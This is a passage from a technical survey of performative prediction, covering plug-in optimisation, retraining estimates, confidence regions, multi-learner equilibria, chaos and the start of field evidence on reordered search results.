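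Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, studied what happens when such a model is wrong. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Deploy models drawn at random from the permitted range, and observe a data point under each.
2. Choose a family of possible distribution maps, and fit its unknown parameters to these observations.
3. Compute the model with the lowest performative risk under the fitted map.

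The last step needs computation but no further deployments. Let PR′ be the performative risk under the fitted map, θ′ its minimiser, and m the largest gap between PR′ and the true risk PR over all models. Then

PR(θ′) ≤ PR′(θ′) + m ≤ PR′(θ_PO) + m ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 2m.

The chosen model is therefore at most 2m worse than the optimum. The gap m comes from sampling error and misspecification. Sampling error shrinks roughly like √(p/n), with n observations and p unknown parameters in the response model. Misspecification error arises because no map in the family is correct, so it does not shrink with more data.

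For example, suppose 95% of people respond as the model assumes, 5% respond arbitrarily, and losses lie between −1 and 1. Misspecification then adds at most 0.2 to the risk. Lin and Zrnic compare this kind of error with that of bandit algorithms, which assume no particular form of response but learn slowly. For a predictor with d parameters, they give the excess risk of such an algorithm after n observations as about n^(−1/(d+1)). Ignoring constants, this is 0.28 for d = 10 and a million observations, while the sampling error of a small response model is about 0.001. A crude response model can therefore be the better choice unless it is badly wrong.

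Their simulations show the same pattern. In one, the true response had a quadratic term but the fitted map was linear. With the fitted map, the excess risk fell quickly and then levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the quadratic term. A derivative-free method improved slowly, and gradient-based retraining soon settled at a suboptimal point. In another simulation, people's cost of changing their features rose with the power 2.5 or 3 of the distance instead of the assumed square, and the fitted model again led quickly to a suboptimal predictor.

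The plug-in optimum can have nearly the lowest possible risk and still be far from the true optimum. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the two when at least one of the two risk functions has curvature. The inequalities above imply a simple version of such a bound. If PR′ has curvature λ, the two optima are at most 2√(m/λ) apart, which is 0.2 for m = 0.01 and λ = 1.

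If people respond to the policy as a whole, the first step of the procedure may also require n full deployments to collect n observations, most of them with randomly chosen and possibly poor models. If people respond only to their own predictions, the operator can instead try many models at once on different people.

### Two rounds of retraining

Ordinary retraining already produces some variation, and Hardt showed that two rounds of it can be enough. The method again assumes an affine response, s + k·x for a deployed level x. In the promotion example, retraining sets each new level to the average response to the last one:

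xₜ₊₁ = s + k·xₜ.

Subtracting this equation for one round from the same equation for the next removes s:

xₜ₊₂ − xₜ₊₁ = k(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ).

The first three promotion levels were 0, 1 and 1.25, so

k = (1.25 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 0.25, and s = 1.25 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.

The stable level is s/(1 − k) = 4/3. Since the platform knows its own loss, it can also compute the performative risk (½ − k)x² − sx, which is lowest at s/(1 − 2k) = 2. The platform can therefore move straight to the optimum after two rounds.

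The calculation works even if retraining does not converge. Annoyed customers respond with 1 at a promotion level of 0 and with −0.2 at a level of 1, which gives k = −1.2, a stable level of 0.4545 and an optimum of 0.294. In this case the platform has to calculate k from the measured responses, not from its own promotion levels. Those levels cannot be negative, so they run 0, 1, 0, which would wrongly suggest k = −1.

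If the effect of a prediction differs between types of item, Hardt's method computes a separate ratio for each type. This works only for types whose predictions changed between rounds.

### When the response is curved, drifting or slow

Three models determine k and s exactly, which leaves no data to test the assumption that the response is constant and affine. The table shows what the platform would conclude in four environments. In the second, the response is 1 + 0.25x − 0.05x², so the effect of promotion levels off. In the third, outside demand rises by 0.1 between the two measurements and then stays at the higher level. In the fourth, demand moves only halfway to its new level in each round.

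| Environment | Levels observed | Estimated k | Estimated optimum | True optimum | Risk at estimated optimum | Risk at stable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine and constant | 0, 1, 1.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.889 |
| Levels off | 0, 1, 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.41 | −0.741 | −0.759 |
| Outside demand rises | 0, 1, 1.35 | 0.35 | 3.33 | 2.2 | −0.889 | −1.076 |
| Responds halfway | 0, 1, 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.33 | 2 | −0.889 | −0.889 |

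When the response levels off or demand drifts, the platform would do better to keep retraining than to act on its estimate. When the response is slow, the delay hides half of the immediate effect, and the estimated optimum happens to equal the stable level.

The problem can be detected with one more round. The ratio of successive changes stays at 0.25 in the affine case, but moves from 0.2 to 0.14 when the response levels off, from 0.35 to 0.25 after the rise in demand, and from 0.125 to 0.625 when customers respond slowly. These ratios are not enough to identify the cause, because a suitable pattern of drift could produce any of the sequences. Hardt derives the general formula for responses that change over time and concludes that the ratio no longer isolates k unless there are restrictions on how the responses change.

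Sampling error matters more as retraining converges, because the steps become shorter. If the platform measures the third level as 1.26 instead of 1.25, its estimated optimum moves from 2 to 2.08. If it waits and uses the levels 1.25, 1.3125 and 1.328 instead, the same 0.01 error in the last level raises its estimate of k to 0.41 and its estimated optimum to 4.44.

### Choosing the distance between deployments

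A learner that follows the gradient of the performative risk needs only the local slope of the response, so a curved response is less of a problem. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the response's slope from differences between past deployments. They assume that the data follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model. They then use the estimated slope of the mean to calculate the part of the gradient that retraining omits.

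Suppose two deployments are a distance h apart, each measured mean has an error of at most δ, and the slope of the response changes by at most M per unit. The error in the estimated slope is at most

2δ/h + Mh/2.

A short distance between the two levels magnifies the measurement error, while a long one averages the slope over more of the curve. The best distance is h = 2√(δ/M), which gives an error of 2√(δM). In the example where demand levels off, M is 0.1. With δ = 0.01, the two levels should be 0.63 apart, and the slope is accurate to within 0.063. Since δ shrinks like 1/√n, halving the error in the slope takes 16 times as many customers.

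In a simulation of pricing five goods, the method of Izzo and colleagues found the revenue-maximising prices, while gradient-based retraining settled on prices that earned less. In a simulated spam filter, their method reduced the loss by about 9% relative to retraining. For a model with p parameters, the method needs at least p past deployments that differ in enough directions. Its guarantee also requires it to stop once the estimated gradient is small, because further steps would be too short to measure the response.

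### How errors carry over between deployments

Estimates of a stable model need error bars too, and feedback complicates these because each round's sampling error changes the data of the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived confidence regions that account for this. Let G be the retraining map, θₜ the model that retraining would reach in round t with unlimited data, and θ̂ₜ the model it reaches with n observations per round. The error in the next round is

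θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁ = [θ̂ₜ₊₁ − G(θ̂ₜ)] + [G(θ̂ₜ) − G(θₜ)].

The first bracket is the new sampling error. The second is the old error after retraining has passed it on, approximately ∇G·(θ̂ₜ − θₜ), where ∇G is the matrix of slopes of the retraining map. For large n, the error θ̂ₜ − θₜ is approximately normal with covariance Vₜ/n, where

V₀ = 0 and Vₜ₊₁ = ∇G·Vₜ·∇Gᵀ + Σₜ.

Here Σₜ is the usual covariance from a single round of fitting. With one parameter and a constant slope k, the variance approaches Σ/(1 − k²). For k = 0.25, as in the promotion example, the standard error is only 3% larger than the usual formula gives. For k = 0.9 it is 2.3 times as large, and a 95% confidence interval from that formula would contain the true value only about 61% of the time.

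To use the recursion, one has to know ∇G, which depends on how the distribution of the data changes with the model. If p(z; θ) is the density of the data under θ, this information is in the score, ∇_θ log p(z; θ), which gives the relative change in the probability of each data point as θ changes. Gao and colleagues proved that

∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹·E[∇ℓ(z; G(θ))·(∇_θ log p(z; θ))ᵀ],

where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss at G(θ). In the promotion example with normally distributed responses, this formula gives exactly ε.

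The score is usually unknown, so they fit a model s(z, θ) of it by making the average of ‖s − ∇_θ log p‖² as small as possible. Expanding the square produces a product of s with the unknown score. The product rule of calculus removes it, because for each parameter θⱼ

E[sⱼ·∂ log p/∂θⱼ] = ∂E[sⱼ]/∂θⱼ − E[∂sⱼ/∂θⱼ].

The learner can estimate the last term using ordinary data from the current model. To estimate the term before it, which is the change in the average of sⱼ when θⱼ changes, the learner deploys a slightly altered model and compares the two averages. This takes one extra deployment per parameter in every round. As with finite differences, the alteration must be small enough to measure a local slope but large enough for its effect to stand out from the noise. The fitted family must also contain the true score.

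These regions cover the model that ideal retraining would have reached by round t. Gao and colleagues extend them to cover the stable model by adding a bound on the remaining distance to it, which shrinks like ρᵗ when the feedback strength ρ is below 1.

They tested the method in simulations with 10,000 repetitions each. In a simulated lending market, higher interest rates drove away low-risk borrowers, which changed the mix of applicants. An education simulation used data from a study of a programme that teaches students that they can develop their ability. A model with four parameters directed the programme towards students with low predicted success, and a neural network fitted to the data generated their later results. The table shows how often regions with nominal 95% coverage contained the stable model.

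| Experiment | Average size of ∇G | Fit once, ignore feedback | Retrain, count only the latest error | Retrain, use the full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, mild feedback | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.572 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Education | 0.131 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

Failing to retrain was much more harmful than leaving out inherited errors, although the enlargement hides part of the harm from leaving them out. Without the enlargement, under strong feedback, regions based only on the latest error covered their target 88.8% of the time, close to the 89% that the formula Σ/(1 − k²) predicts for k = 0.572. Regions based on the full recursion covered it 94.7% of the time. Correcting for inherited errors made little difference in the education experiment and in a test on language-model routing, but an operator would need some estimate of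 ∇G to know that in advance.

The theory assumes a fixed number of rounds and large samples. It also assumes that the density changes smoothly with the model, which excludes abrupt responses. The theory concerns stable models, which may be far from optimal.

### Affecting people and learning about them

An organisation often trains a model on one group and then applies it to a larger one. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, examined how well this works if either group reacts to the predictions. Suppose that at most m of the n people in the sample change in response to each model. Their bound on the excess risk in the original, unaffected population has the form

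sampling error + C·(m/n)^(1/q),

where q is 1 if one measures changes in the data by the earth mover's distance. The constant C can grow exponentially with the number of retraining rounds if the response is strong. A larger sample removes the sampling error but not the other term, unless the share of people affected also shrinks. The more a model changes the people in its sample, the less those people resemble everyone else.

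If the larger group reacts as well, the worst case is that the predictions hold in the sample but fail in the population. For example, drivers in a San Francisco trial might follow an app's advice and make its forecasts come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. The model would then look accurate in the trial but fail after general release.

Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the model fitted before anyone reacted has the best guarantee, but that later data are useful for estimating how many people will react. If 50, 30 and 10 people in a sample of 1,000 change over three rounds, a bound based on the largest number gives 95% confidence that the share of the population that reacts is below 6.1%. Pooling all three rounds lowers this bound to 3.5%. Pooling assumes that the share is the same in every round, which is doubtful if the first deployment causes most of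 the reaction.

They illustrated the bounds with records from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Job centres may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who receives training, and effective training makes the predicted unemployment less likely. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one recorded feature change within 14 days. For a model refitted to the changed data, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the average loss in the original population exceeds the training loss by at most 0.3 nats, the unit of logistic loss. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this, and the changed records account for the other 0.29.

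A bound of 0.3 is loose, since predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69. The records also contain no predictions, so they do not show how many of the 1,816 changes a prediction would have caused. In a second exercise with 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulated training for 1% to 50% of them and assumed that everyone trained found work. The bound rose with the share trained. The researchers present both exercises as illustrations, and neither measures how much accuracy the agency would lose in practice.

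This trade-off is compatible with the need for variation because the two results concern different questions. A large intervention can reveal its own effect, as in the promotion example, where larger changes in promotion make the response easier to measure, but it obscures what people would have done without it. An agency could learn both what training does and what people would do without it by choosing at random who receives training among people with similar risks, and recording the choice. The people not chosen would go without training so that the estimate could be improved.

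### When an experiment is worth its cost

For a single promotion level, we can calculate when an experiment saves at least as much loss later as it adds. Suppose the platform is at its stable level and tries two other levels for one round each, half a unit above and half a unit below. Together, the two trials raise the loss by 2(½ − ε) × 0.5² compared with staying at the stable level. The table assumes that they reveal the optimum exactly.

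| Sensitivity ε | Cost of the two trials | Gain per later round | Rounds needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.245 | 0.00005 | about 4,700 |

When the response is weak, the stable level is already so close to the optimum that knowing the response precisely would improve the policy very little. A low upper limit on ε from past data can therefore be enough to decide against an experiment.

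The calculation counts only the platform's profit. A borrower given a randomly increased interest rate may default because of it, and gains nothing from the better model that follows. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite concerns about users' welfare, harm to third parties and the commercial value of accurate predictions as reasons not to randomise, and note that lending regulation currently rules out random interest rates.

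Some evidence is much easier to obtain. An operator that records its predictions can estimate the response from existing cutoffs and past model updates, without any new disruption to people. Introducing a planned update in some regions before others also helps to separate the response from drift. However, according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, benchmark data sets rarely include the deployed model's predictions.

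A random rule with known probabilities can also replace repeated perturbations. In the education experiment, Gao and colleagues knew each student's probability of entering the programme, so they could calculate the score exactly. If the score had been unknown, a four-parameter model over 24 rounds would have needed 96 extra deployments. The known rule avoids these deployments but still leaves some students without help by chance.

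### Many parameters and untried policies

Perturbing each parameter separately is impractical for a model with a million parameters. Perturbing all parameters at once in random directions, as Chen and Huang do for policies, avoids testing each one separately but needs many directions to average out the noise. Izzo and colleagues leave high-dimensional models and responses without a known parametric form to future work.

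If people react only to a few aspects of a model, the learner has less to estimate. But it has to choose those aspects correctly. Lin and Zrnic show that omitting a parameter that matters leaves an error proportional to that parameter's effect, however large the sample. They suggest neural networks as more flexible models of the response, but give no guarantee for them. They also say that existing methods may all work poorly for a learner with very little prior knowledge.

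Estimates of the response can also be less accurate far from past policies, even with a single parameter. If the slope of the response changes by up to 0.1 per unit of the parameter, a straight line with exactly the right local slope can be off by 0.0125 at a distance of half a unit and by 1.25 at a distance of five units. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend making small updates that stay near the deployed model and collecting new data after each one.

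Small updates can miss a distant optimum. In the example with two product lines and ε = 0.6, a platform at −6 that follows the true slope moves to −10, although the optimum is at 10. If the platform instead fits a straight line to the responses at −6 and −5.5, it finds the optimum at once, but only because it assumes that the line continues for another 15 units. No data near −6 can test that assumption. The confidence regions of Gao and colleagues describe the models that retraining reaches, so they do not help with a distant model that nobody has deployed. Bandit methods test distant models directly, but the exploration they require grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It remains open how a learner could explore far from its current policy with a useful limit on both the number of deployments and the harm they cause.

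## What happens when several learners change the same environment?

Drivers in the same city follow different navigation apps, and borrowers compare several banks. Each company's data therefore depend on its rivals' models as well as its own, and can change even in a round when the company changes nothing. Whether retraining stabilizes depends on how strongly, and by what route, the learners affect one another.

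*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game in which each of n learners deploys a model xᵢ and then receives data from a distribution Dᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) that depends on every deployed model. For example, apps that predict travel times on the same roads all face the same distribution. Universities receive different applications, but applicants write them with several universities' admission rules in mind. In these examples, each learner's loss contains only its own model, so the learners affect one another only through the data.

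### Two kinds of equilibrium

In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each learner's model has the lowest loss on the data that all the deployed models jointly produce. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no learner can lower its loss by changing its own model while the others keep theirs, even after accounting for how the change would affect its data. Only the learners are players in this game, and the population's reaction to their models is taken as given. With a single learner, the Nash equilibrium is therefore the performative optimum.

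As with a single learner, the slope of learner i's expected loss has two parts, which Narang and colleagues call Pᵢ (the effect of changing xᵢ with the data held fixed) and Qᵢ (the effect of changing xᵢ through its influence on the data). If the losses are convex and no model is at the edge of its permitted range, Pᵢ = 0 for every learner at a stable equilibrium, while Pᵢ + Qᵢ = 0 for every learner at a Nash equilibrium.

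In this example, two platforms each have the promotion loss used throughout, x²/2 − xz. The average response is 1 + 0.2x₁ + bx₂ for platform 1 and 1 + 0.2x₂ + bx₁ for platform 2, where b is the effect of the rival's promotion. When b = −0.2, promotion only moves customers from one platform to the other, and when b = 0.1, it attracts customers to both.

| Outcome | Promotion by each (b = −0.2) | Loss of each | Promotion by each (b = 0.1) | Loss of each |
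|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 1 | −0.5 | 1.43 | −1.02 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.25 | −0.469 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Lowest total loss | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |

When the platforms only take customers from each other, both do better if they ignore their own effect on demand. Counting it leads each to promote more, and the extra promotion cancels out. When promotion enlarges the market for both, both do better if they count the effect. Narang and colleagues say it is an open question how either equilibrium compares with the social optimum in general. The table leaves out the customers, whose interests may differ from those of both platforms.

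### When parallel retraining converges

Suppose all learners refit at once, each to its own latest data. Let εᵢ be the most that learner i's data can move per unit of change in the joint list of models, and let ρᵢ = εᵢβᵢ/μᵢ be the corresponding feedback strength. Narang and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

√(ρ₁² + … + ρₙ²) < 1.

The proof applies the single-learner argument to the joint list of models. The condition becomes harder to meet as more learners join. If each has ρᵢ = 0.3, it holds for 11 learners but fails for 12.

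Their conditions for finding a Nash equilibrium are stricter. The aggregate must be below one half, and the data must respond in a way that resembles mixture dominance. In an example with competing election forecasters, the second condition holds if rivals' effects are small relative to each forecaster's own.

Derivative-free methods are as slow with several learners as with one. They need about d²/δ² rounds, where d is the total number of parameters across all learners and δ is the permitted squared distance from the equilibrium. If the data respond linearly to the deployed models, the learners can estimate the response as they go by deploying slightly perturbed models, which reduces the number of rounds to about d/δ.

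### Who affects whom

A single aggregate number hides the route that feedback takes. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace it with a matrix. Let aᵢⱼ be the most that learner i's average gradient can change per unit of change in learner j's model. Dividing by the curvature of learner i's loss gives the entry

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ,

which limits how far learner i's refitted model can move per unit of change in learner j's model. The matrix Γ of these entries is the *reflexivity matrix*. Its diagonal contains each learner's effect on itself.

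The convergence proof follows errors from round to round:

1. Let eⱼ be the distance between learner j's models in two different runs of retraining.
2. After one more round, learner i's models differ by at most Γᵢ₁e₁ + … + Γᵢₙeₙ, so the new list of distances is at most Γ times the old one.
3. After t rounds, the distances are at most Γᵗ times the initial ones.
4. The powers Γᵗ shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

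Mahrous and Di Pietro then choose a weight for each learner so that the largest weighted distance shrinks in every round. This proves that there is exactly one stable equilibrium and that retraining reaches it from any starting point.

For example, suppose four learners form a ring in which each learner's data depend only on its neighbour's model, with strength 0.7. An error of 1 in learner 1 becomes an error of 0.7 in learner 2, 0.49 in learner 3 and 0.343 in learner 4, and returns to learner 1 as about 0.24. The spectral radius is 0.7, so retraining converges, but the older aggregate is √(4 × 0.7²) = 1.4, which is too large to guarantee convergence.

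| Four learners | Aggregate | Spectral radius | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moved only by its neighbour, with strength 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | Converges |
| Each moved by all four, itself included, with strength 0.35 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Diverges if all effects are positive |

Errors can grow before they shrink, even when the spectral radius is below 1. If learner 1 affects learner 2 with strength 10 and learner 2 affects learner 1 with strength 0.01, the spectral radius is about 0.32. But an error of 1 in learner 1 becomes an error of 10 in learner 2, which then becomes an error of 0.1 in learner 1.

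The matrix also omits the signs of the effects, so a spectral radius above 1 does not prove that retraining fails. Suppose each of two learners affects itself with strength 0.6, learner 2 raises learner 1's response with strength 0.6, and learner 1 lowers learner 2's response with the same strength. The spectral radius of Γ is 1.2, but because the effects partly cancel, the actual retraining map multiplies errors by about 0.85 per round.

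### Measuring the sensitivity

Learners seldom know the constants in these conditions. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) replaces sensitivity and smoothness with a single quantity that learners can estimate from past rounds. For each learner, this is the largest change in the average gradient per unit of change in the deployed models, within the region that retraining visits. Retraining converges if the square root of the sum of the squares of these quantities is below the common curvature μ. When this condition fails, the paper's algorithm adjusts the losses to raise μ. In simulated games between prediction platforms, oil producers and ride-share firms, the algorithm converged faster and to lower losses than five other methods.

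"Arbitrary" in the title means that learners need not know the form of the distribution map. There must still be a limit on how much the gradient changes per unit of change in the models, which excludes jumps. The largest change in past rounds may also understate how much the gradient changes elsewhere.

The condition is again an aggregate, so it would require μ above 1.4 in the ring, where retraining already converges at μ = 1. Raising μ to meet the condition can distort the outcome. If each learner's response is 1 plus 0.7 times its neighbour's model, a penalty on large models that raises μ to 1.5 moves the stable level from 3.33 to 1.25.

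### What the lower bound above 1 shows

Mahrous and Di Pietro also constructed systems with a spectral radius just above 1 in which every learning method does badly for a while. The version with one learner contains the whole idea. A learner deploys w and sees the outcome

Y = sΔ + (1 + c)w + noise,

where s is either +1 or −1, the learner does not know which, and c is a small positive number. The noise has variance 8Δ²/c. The argument has three steps:

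1. The stable points for the two signs are −Δ/c and +Δ/c, so a small c puts them far apart.
2. If w is on the wrong side of zero, the excess loss in that round is at least Δ²/2.
3. The noise is so large that no method can reliably identify s within 1/(2c) rounds.

The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to time over that horizon, which is 50 rounds at c = 0.01. With several learners, the same structure appears along one direction of their joint models, and pooling all their observations would not help.

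This result covers a constructed family over a limited horizon. Mahrous and Di Pietro say it does not imply that every system above the threshold is unlearnable, and they leave open which ones remain learnable.

The same three steps work with 1 − c in place of 1 + c, because the stable points are just as far apart, the noise is the same and the wrong sign does as much harm. The bound therefore also does not show that learning suddenly becomes harder at 1. The guarantee below 1 avoids this difficulty by assuming that learners refit to exact, noise-free averages, so the change at 1 is in the general guarantee for exact retraining.

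### From stability to chaos

Learners that take small steps can converge even when the spectral radius is far above 1, but too many of them can make the system chaotic. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied learners that all predict the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price. Each model θᵢ consists of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the outcome is

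y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ)·x + noise.

The vector x contains the features, θ₀ is the part of the relationship that nobody influences, and λᵢ measures fund i's influence, for example through its capital. The outcome moves in the opposite direction to the forecasts. In every round, each fund multiplies each of its weights by e^(−η × gradient), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the features' covariance matrix is positive definite, the system has a single stable point, which also minimises the total loss.

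In their simulation there are two features, with variances 3 and 7, and all funds start from the same model. One number p, the weight on the first feature, then describes every fund. With L = λ₁ + … + λₙ as the total influence, each round replaces p by p′, where

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) − 20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7).

The stable point is p = 0.7. Near it, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so the funds return to it only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.476. At η = 0.05, L must be below about 8.5. The table starts from p = 0.2.

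| Total influence L | First rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2, 0.753, 0.700, 0.700 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.984, 0.729, 0.661 | Alternates between about 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 14 | 0.2, 0.998, 0.838, 0.394 | Chaotic |

If every fund has an influence of 1, the market settles with four funds and becomes chaotic with fourteen, even though no fund has changed its method. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of funds the market can hold before it becomes unstable.

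Piliouras and Yu proved that both convergence and chaos occur in more general settings. With fixed influences and under mild conditions, the learners converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. For any fixed learning rate shared by all learners, with two features and a suitable covariance matrix, the system is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke once total influence exceeds some level. This means that there are uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close but never stay close. The proof assumes that the funds have identical models, and it does not show that most starting points behave this way. In the simulation at L = 14, the chaos persisted when the funds estimated their gradients from noisy samples.

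In this example Γᵢⱼ equals λⱼ, so the spectral radius is L. At L = 4, funds that fully refit each round would swing between weights of 0 and 1, while funds with a learning rate of 0.05 settle within three rounds. The reflexivity threshold therefore applies to full retraining, and a slower method can have a very different limit.

### Stable histories

The no-regret argument for a single learner holds however the environment responds to the deployed model, and Farina and Perdomo extended it to many learners with almost the same proof. Suppose each learner runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data for T rounds. Their joint history is the mixture that gives equal weight to each round's list of deployed models. On the data from this history, no single fixed model would have lowered a learner's average loss by more than that learner's regret divided by T.

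The bound does not depend on the number of learners or how strongly they influence one another, so the 22,500 rounds calculated earlier for gradient descent are enough for two learners or for 2,000. However, the steps must shrink over time or be small enough for the planned number of rounds. A fixed learning rate like the one in the hedge fund model does not in general make regret vanish.

Such a history falls short of a Nash equilibrium in two ways. First, it may depend on coordination between the learners. Suppose each of two learners tries to predict an outcome that equals the other's model. If both deploy 0 on even days and 1 on odd days, neither ever makes an error, so the history is stable. In a Nash equilibrium, however, any randomisation by the learners must be independent. If each learner tosses its own coin to choose between 0 and 1, they disagree half the time and each has an expected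 squared error of 0.5. Either learner could halve its error by always predicting 0.5.

Judging alternatives on the history also treats the data as fixed, even though a different policy would have changed them. In the two-platform example with b = −0.2, constant promotion of 1 by both platforms is perfectly stable. Yet either platform could lower its loss from −0.5 to −0.533 by raising its level to 1.33, because its own promotion would bring in more customers.

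### Two banks competing for borrowers

In some small games, both the learners' latest strategies and the average of their strategies over time converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applies such a result to two competing lenders. Each bank chooses between a lenient policy, with a low credit threshold and a high interest rate, and a strict policy, with a high threshold and a low rate. If only one bank accepts a customer, the customer goes to that bank. If both do, the customer takes the lower rate, or picks at random if the rates are equal.

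A customer who repays with probability y at interest rate r is worth (1 + r)y − (1 − y) to the bank. Suppose repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lenient policy has a threshold of 0.5 and a rate of 40%, and the strict policy has a threshold of 0.75 and a rate of 20%. Bank 1's profit per applicant is then as follows.

| Bank 1's policy | Bank 2 is lenient | Bank 2 is strict |
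|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| Strict | 0.231 | 0.116 |

Each bank does better by choosing the opposite of its rival's policy. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one bank is strict and the other lenient, and a third in which both randomise.

Wang and colleagues analysed banks that multiply the probability of each policy by e^(η × expected profit) in every round and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. In a game like this one, the banks end up with opposite policies if their starting probabilities differ even slightly. If they start with exactly the same probabilities, they converge to the randomised equilibrium, as long as η is not too large. Two otherwise identical banks can end up serving different customers, and their starting probabilities determine which bank earns 0.231 and which earns 0.125.

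The banks would earn more in total if both were lenient, but then the most reliable borrowers would pay 40% instead of 20%. A welfare measure that counts only the learners would leave out this loss to borrowers.

The convergence result covers symmetric games with two players and two actions, where both players use the same learning rate. The update also requires the expected profit of the policy a bank is not using, including profit from the customers that policy would attract. A bank cannot read this directly from its own loan records.

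### Several policies in one decision process

When several learners share an environment, each one's actions change the situations the others face, and their joint policy can also change the rewards and transition probabilities. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) studies this in games with a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a learner's value whenever that learner alone changes its policy in a fixed environment. Some congestion games have this property.

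Sahitaj and colleagues proved that a stable equilibrium exists if rewards and transitions have finite sensitivities ε_r and ε_p, here per unit of change in the joint policy. It is also an approximate Nash equilibrium. With S states and discount factor γ, changing the joint policy by one unit changes the environment enough to alter any policy's value by at most

δ = [ε_r + γ·ε_p·√S/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ).

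An agent that leaves the stable equilibrium can therefore gain at most δ times the distance it moves its policy. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to 0.01, δ is about 2.9. Two policies can be up to 4.5 units apart, so the bound can reach about 13. No value exceeds 10, so the bound excludes nothing for large policy changes. With sensitivities of 0.001, the gain is at most about 1.3.

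The agents can look for a stable equilibrium independently, each following the gradient of its own value. After a finite number of rounds, it is guaranteed only that at least one of the deployed joint policies is approximately stable, with an error that grows with the environment's response. Averaging the policies does not solve this, because the average policy also changes the environment and may not be the best choice in the environment that results. Sahitaj and colleagues proved that the latest policies converge to an exact stable equilibrium under one method, independent natural policy gradient, but did not establish how fast. In simulated distancing and congestion games, methods of this type also handled the environment's response better than ordinary gradient ascent.

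### Learners that overlook or anticipate each other

Narang and colleagues assume that learners can see each other's models, since a population can only react to models that are in some sense public. Plain retraining does not use this information when each learner's loss contains only its own model. But a learner that wants to account for its own effect on the data has to separate that effect from those of its rivals, which is difficult if it does not know who the rivals are or when they retrain.

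Parallel retraining can completely hide a learner's own effect. In the two-platform example with b = −0.2, both platforms start at 0, observe a response of 1 and raise promotion to 1. Each platform's response stays at 1 because the rival's promotion lowers it by as much as the platform's own promotion raises it. A platform that applies the two-round estimate from the previous section concludes that promotion has no effect, although its true effect is 0.2. If the rival had stayed at 0, the response would have risen to 1.2 and the estimate would have been correct.

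Staggered updates or independent random changes would separate the two effects, but rivals have little reason to arrange them. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that an outside shock can also distort measurements of the reflexivity matrix, because a shock that changes both learner j's model and learner i's data looks the same as an effect of j on i. They leave open whether estimates of the spectral radius would predict instability in practice.

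A learner may also plan around its rivals' retraining. Suppose platform 1 knows that platform 2 always refits to its latest data. If platform 1 commits to a promotion level of 1.5, platform 2 lowers its own from 1 to 0.875. Platform 1's loss falls from −0.5 to −0.5625, while platform 2's rises to −0.383. If both platforms commit to 1.5, each has a loss of −0.375, which is worse than at either the stable or the Nash equilibrium. The convergence results above cover learners that refit, follow gradients or reweight their options in response to the latest conditions, but not learners that model how their rivals will retrain. It is unclear whether or where such learners would settle.

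## How strong are these effects in deployed systems?

The clearest field evidence concerns people's immediate response to a single change. Moving a search result down one place cuts its clicks by almost half. A warning that a student may drop out seems to raise the student's chance of graduating by about five percentage points, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The feedback strength ρ also depends on how the system learns from the changed behaviour, so neither figure is an estimate of ρ.

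### Reordering search results

As outsiders, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) could not change a search engine's ranking, so in *An engine not a camera* they used a browser extension to change the results pages that 85 volunteers saw in their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each query, the extension hid the results page, applied a randomly chosen arrangement and revealed the page, usually within about 40 milliseconds. If someone repeated a query, the arrangement stayed the same. The volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers dropped each person's first four days and any pages on which the extension could not reliably identify the results. Almost 99% of these clicks were on Google.

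| Change to the Google results page | Share of its clicks that the result loses |
|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | 44% (from 43% of all clicks to 24%) |
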